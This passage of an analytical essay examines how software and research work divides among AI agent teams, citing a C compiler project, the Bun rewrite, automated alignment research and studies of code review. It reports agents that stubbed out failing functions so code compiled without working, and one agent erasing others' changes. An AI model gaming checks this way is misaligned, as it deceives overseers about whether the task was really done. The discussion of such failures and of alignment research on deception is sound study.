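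Separate lines of research can still be worth having. If five approaches each have an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 41 per cent. This is compatible with Soares's claim, since trying more approaches makes success more likely without making any one of them finish sooner. His claim also applies mainly to people who set directions. Once someone has turned an idea into a list of experiments, others can run them in parallel, as the Equational Theories contributors could each claim a task.

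Polymath is a partial counterexample, because six experts combined their efforts on a problem with no agreed method. But they all knew what a proof was. A participant could abandon a favourite approach when someone else's worked, because nobody doubted that the result answered the question. If alignment researchers can't agree that a result makes AI systems safer, one group's success may give another no reason to change its approach. Larger teams would then help only after the field had settled some of these disagreements.

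Soares based the claim on his own impression of a small field, so it is weak evidence about research in general. Even within that field, his observation doesn't show whether the problem is hard to divide or whether the researchers chose to work separately. Someone with an original idea may prefer to pursue it even when helping a colleague would be more useful.

### Projects missing from the record

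Accounts of successful divided projects are easier to find than accounts of failed ones. If 20 of 100 projects succeed, and people write up 18 of the successes but only 8 of the failures, 69 per cent of the published accounts will describe a success, although only 20 per cent of the projects succeeded. Wentworth's criticism of bureaucracies has the opposite bias, towards failures, because he relied on memories of teams that coordinated badly.

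Large datasets can leave out failures too. Gote and colleagues included only projects that were still active in 2020, so their data would miss a project that took on many developers and collapsed before then. This could make adding people look safer than it is.

People also choose which projects to divide. Bolan and colleagues say they chose their mathematical goal because it suited crowds and computers. The project's success shows that more than fifty people, many of them strangers, can produce reliable mathematics together, but not how often other research problems would allow this. Team size isn't random either. Large teams may look better than they are because promising projects attract more contributors, or worse because managers add people to projects already in trouble.

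A fair comparison would randomly assign similar projects to divided and undivided teams, but companies rarely pay for the same work twice, and some projects are too large for any undivided team. Boeing developed the 787 only once, so nobody knows how late the plane would have been if Boeing had done more of the design itself.

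## AI agents given research and coordination work

AI agents now work on software and research projects that would take people months, and they leave a record of nearly every change they make. Most published accounts of these projects come from companies that sell the agents, so the accounts probably overrepresent successes. In some projects, a program could test each piece as soon as an agent finished it, while in others only an expert could judge the result, and only once it was complete.

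### Sixteen agents and one fault

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. It describes how he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. He wanted a compiler for the language C that could handle the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In two weeks, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could do so, at a cost of just under $20,000.

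No agent managed the others. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, much as contributors to the Equational Theories Project claimed theirs with a comment. When it finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and released the claim. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one.

This stopped working when the agents began to compile the kernel, which was in effect one large test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes, so they got no further than one agent would have.

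Carlini split the job again using GCC, an established C compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault lay outside the selection. If it failed, the agent could switch some files back to GCC and try again. Halving a selection of 64 files six times, for example, would find a single troublesome file. The agents tested different selections, so they found and fixed different faults.

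GCC served the same purpose as the clicks in Simon's defective safe because it let the agents tell which piece was wrong. A few faults still depended on pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

A job that looks indivisible may therefore only need to be divided differently. But in this case a person had to notice the problem and work out the new division. That division relied on a finished compiler that already did everything the new one was supposed to do, and no such reference exists for the first program of its kind.

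The agents also reached a limit near the end, when new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining faults but did not fully succeed. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who has designed several well-known compilers and programming languages. Lattner compared the result to a "competent textbook implementation". The comparison fits, because the standard design of a compiler has been in textbooks for decades, so the agents had little need to invent their own way of dividing the work.

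### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that AI agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 agents running at the peak. They used about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some agents wrote code, others reviewed it and another applied the corrections. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, put the cost at around $165,000 and estimated that three engineers would have needed a year.

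A program's files depend on one another, so Sumner settled the shared decisions first. He spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. A workflow then examined every field of every data structure and proposed how long its memory should remain in use. Two agents reviewed each proposal, and the results went into a table that all the translating agents could consult. The guide and the table served the same purpose as the glossary in the translation example. Sumner tested both on three files before starting on all 1,448.

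The agents still got in one another's way because they shared a folder, a problem unrelated to the program itself. Two minutes into the full run, one agent set aside all the unsaved changes in the folder, another restored them, and a third erased them. Sumner banned the commands that did this and divided the agents among four copies of the code.

The way the work was divided changed as it went on. Agents translated the code file by file, but Sumner also wanted it split into about 100 packages, and some of these depended on each other in a circle, so none of them could be compiled first. One workflow worked out where to put the code causing these circular dependencies, and another moved it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided by package. They then divided the failing tests.

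Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they applied to both versions, and they made over a million checks. Compilation alone would have been a poor test. When Sumner asked for every package to compile, some agents replaced functions that contained errors with empty ones, so the code compiled but the program no longer did what it should. He had the reviewing agents reject such workarounds. Reviewers saw only the change itself, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, so they were less likely to accept that agent's excuses.

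Bun has acknowledged 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One was a failed handoff, in which an agent gave a setting the temporary value 64 and noted that a later phase would supply the real one. No later phase restored the original value of 2,048, so the number of long file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272. According to Sumner, two agents had reviewed every line, including that one, and the tests missed the fault because none used that many names.

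Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the cost and the estimate of a year's work come from an interested party. Outsiders can judge the software more easily, since anyone can run it. Like the compiler project, though, this one had a working example of the right behaviour. It shows how well agents can divide a translation, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they would have designed Bun.

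### Searching the web in parallel

Looking up facts is also easy to divide. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a tool in which a lead agent plans a search, creates subagents to carry out parts of it and writes the answer. On the company's own test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Each company's board can be looked up and checked without knowing the others.

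Anthropic's teams also typically used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. A single agent used about 4 times as many as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On a separate web-search test, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the 90 per cent gain may therefore come from using more tokens.

Early versions of Anthropic's system divided the work badly. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 shortage while two others repeated each other's searches about 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed a stated goal, a format for its answer, advice on sources and clear limits on its task.

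Testers noticed that the agents preferred pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. These boundaries couldn't prevent that. An answer could match its source and still be unreliable, and adding subagents with the same preference would only have produced more such answers.

### Research with a score

Anthropic has also supported work on agents that do research on AI alignment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents did better than human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended this approach to ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user and revealing private information.

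Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score. It then posted the method and result in a forum where the other four could read them and build on the code.

Each fault had three to five tests, and the score combined them by multiplying. If a method closes a share cᵢ of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result on test i, its score on n tests is

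(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n).

An agent that closes 60 per cent of the gap on each of three tests scores 0.60. An agent that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent scores only 0.43, although its ordinary average is higher, at 63 per cent. So an agent can't do well by improving on some tests and neglecting one.

The best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on tests the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one. According to Anthropic, agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy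 measurements is usually too high.

The agents mostly made repeated attempts at a whole task, like the team in Tang and colleagues' proof, rather than dividing it into parts. Their attempts also varied little. On flattery, 98 per cent of the methods used the same basic technique. Sharing results seemed to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the score on flattery fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, though they ran each version only once.

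The results also show how separate checks can all miss a loss. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but each ability test was so small that a drop of up to about 11 points could count as noise. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten methods passed. If only chance had moved the scores, all ten would have fallen about once in 1,000 times. That figure assumes the runs were independent, and some shared a starting model, but the ten results together still give good reason to suspect a real loss that no single result established.

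### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, two questions that no benchmark could score, each taken from an unpublished paper. One was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the kind of data a model receives has changed. An agent that could create helpers had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and separate funds for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

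Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had completed nearly all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

The agents misjudged what their experiments had established. In the study of personalities, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. In the other study, the agent tested six ways of detecting changed data, found no advantage, and concluded that no advantage was possible. If one in five sensible methods worked, six chosen at random would all fail 26 per cent of the time, so six failures, even in experiments run without error, are weak evidence that every method would fail.

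Feedback didn't correct this. The agents repeatedly asked AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers found several of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them alongside many minor complaints. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of collecting better evidence. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

A failing software test usually gives a programmer something specific to repair. A comment that the evidence is too thin may mean abandoning three days of work, and an agent that handles comments one at a time can answer all of them without considering whether to start over. Chen's agents didn't face that decision, because training a poor method took only half an hour and they could see from its score that they should try another.

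The two experiments also differed in ways other than the availability of a score, including the number of agents and how they shared results, so comparing them can't isolate the score's effect. Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers. Their graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and had already answered the questions in their own way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed similarly when one task was repeated with it. The researchers plan to test newer models, which may do better.

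### More code than people can release

Even in software, where tests are plentiful, faster agents don't speed up every stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on their use of AI. With tools that complete lines of code, developers saved 40 per cent more changes to their code. The cumulative rise was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and the number of releases by 30 per cent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total app use did not.

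Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with this elasticity shows how severe the limit can be. Let A be AI effort, H human effort and Y the output, all equal to 1 at the start, and let a be the weight of AI effort. Then

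Y = [aA⁻³ + (1 − a)H⁻³]^(−1/3).

If AI effort rises by 180 per cent, to 2.8 times its starting level, a weight of 0.57 reproduces the 30 per cent rise in releases. With that weight, unlimited AI effort would raise releases by only 32 per cent, much as Amdahl's law limits the gain from extra processors. If AI effort stayed at 2.8 times its starting level and people doubled their effort, releases would be 132 per cent above their starting level. Saved changes are a crude measure of AI effort, since agents may save their work more often without doing more of it. The estimate also reflects present working habits, and firms may reorganise the stages that hold them back.

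One of those stages is review, in which a colleague normally reads each proposed change, or pull request, before developers add it to shared code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for code written by AI. A team that proposed 180 per cent more changes, all written by AI, and reviewed each one would therefore need about three times as many rounds of review.

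Many teams instead review less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined open AI research code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI, and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the researchers call "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got approval faster than core members, although they are presumably less likely to know how a change affects other parts of it.

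Less review doesn't necessarily mean more faults. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined what developers at a company with a "2x mandate" did after merging code. Within a week of merging AI-written code, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a fix, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They were busier in general, and the study found no significant excess of fixes. The researchers call the result suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code. A week or two is also too short to discover a security hole that nobody has yet exploited.

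### Six parts of coordination

Review is one kind of coordination, the work of making separate contributions fit together. People also coordinate without building anything, such as when they agree on a date or a policy. The parts of this work differ greatly in how they can be divided. Suppose ten towns are considering a shared hospital and want AI agents to do as much of the planning as possible.

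Gathering views is the easiest part to divide. One agent's interview with a resident doesn't depend on another's, so agents could interview 10,000 people at once. Combining the answers is harder, because a minority's concern can be lost when small batches are summarized. The agents could avoid this by reporting a count for every concern, even one that a single person raised. A program could then add up the counts, and nobody would have to judge whether a concern is important enough to mention. The agents would need an agreed list of names for the concerns, or "parking" and "nowhere to leave the car" would be counted separately.

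Drafting an agreement depends on the gathered material but is harder to divide, because a definition in the second clause can change the meaning of the ninth. Anthropic's research system similarly has many agents search and one lead agent combine their findings. Several agents could each write a complete draft for the towns to compare, but this would repeat the drafting rather than divide it.

Scheduling is easy to split among agents when people have plenty of free time. Suppose ten mayors must meet in one of 40 slots, and each is free for a random 80 per cent of them. On average, about four slots suit everybody. If each agent reports whether its mayor is free for each of the 40 slots, a program can find the common ones at once. If each agent sends only its mayor's three favourite slots, there will almost certainly be none in common, so what the agents report matters as much here as in Ao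 and colleagues' example with two appointment books. If each mayor is free only half the time, there will usually be no common slot, and somebody must move another meeting, which involves people who have nothing to do with the hospital.

Splitting a negotiation by issue can make everyone worse off. Suppose two towns disagree about where to build a hospital and who pays for it. The first town gives location 80 points and money 20, and the second gives location 20 and money 80. If one pair of agents negotiates the location, another negotiates the money, and both pairs split the difference, each town gets 50 points. A single pair that handles both issues can give the first town its preferred site and the second its preferred payment terms, for 80 points each. Separate pairs can't find this trade because each sees only one issue.

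Dai's defence of HCH relied on all the copies wanting the same thing, but agents bargaining for different towns have different clients. An agent that truthfully reveals the highest price its town would pay may end up paying it, so even copies of the same model can't simply pool everything they know.

Combining contributions can produce errors even when each contribution is correct. Carlini's agents often made conflicting edits but usually resolved them, and tests showed whether the combined program still worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that agents could combine sound pieces of research into an overconfident judgement that an AI system is safe. For example, five studies may each correctly find that a different test catches 90 per cent of dangerous behaviour. An agent that assumes the tests fail independently would estimate that one case in 100,000 escapes all five.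 If the tests all miss the same cases, one in ten escapes, which is 10,000 times the estimate.

Deciding can change its result when people divide it. Suppose a council of three will build the hospital only if it is both needed and affordable:

| Member | Is it needed? | Is it affordable? | Should the towns build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
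| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council builds the hospital if it votes on each question and combines the answers, but not if it votes on the whole proposal. No member has reasoned badly, and better agents wouldn't remove the conflict. The members have to choose a procedure, and once they know one another's opinions, they are in effect choosing the result.

### Dividing what is left

One argument against giving coordination to teams of agents is that coordination is the work left over after a project has been divided. People hand out the independent pieces first and keep whatever depends on everything else, so a second attempt to split what remains should succeed less often than the first. Suppose a 1,000-hour project contains 900 hours of independent tasks and 100 hours of coordination. If the coordination were as easy to divide as the original project, splitting it would leave only 10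 hours. It should leave more, because those 100 hours already resisted division once.

Some of the evidence fits this. In Santos's tax experiment, splitting the work among five agents moved most of the errors to the last step, where one agent had to reconcile what the others had written. Demirer and colleagues found the smallest gains near the end of production. Kirgis's agents did the engineering but could not judge the overall result.

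One reply is that coordination often consists of many small decisions, which agents can divide among themselves. For example, the decisions in Bun's memory table affected the whole program, but agents could examine the fields one at a time and have other agents review each proposal. Agents also carried out the workflow that untangled the circular packages, which was coordination work too.

Another reply is that a shared record can replace much of the discussion. Carlini's agents had task files and tests instead of a manager, and Chen's had a forum. Creating such a record also doesn't have to take longer for a larger project. Sumner spent three hours on the translation guide for 1,448 files, or about seven seconds per file, and a program twice as large with the same patterns could have used much the same guide.

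These replies are convincing for building software, where tests show whether the separate decisions fit together. They also apply to gathering views and to most scheduling, since a program can add counts or compare calendars. They are much weaker for bargaining and deciding, because no test can establish that the hospital is in the right town when the towns disagree about the criteria. Tomašev and colleagues proposed delegating only what someone can verify precisely, which would leave that choice with the towns.

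People also made some of the choices in the projects that divided best. Sumner let agents decide how long each piece of memory should last, but he read the guide and the table himself, watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, and changed the instructions when agents took shortcuts. After all the tests passed, he confirmed that they had actually run before merging the new code.
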